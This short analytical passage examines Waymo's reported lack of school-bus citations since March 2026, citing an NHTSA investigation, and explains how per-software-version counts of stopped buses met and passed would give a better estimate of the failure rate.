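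Waymo says it has had no citations involving school buses since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That is encouraging, but fewer school buses run in summer, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known incident. To estimate the failure rate, Waymo would need to count how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed, and report the figures separately for each software version.
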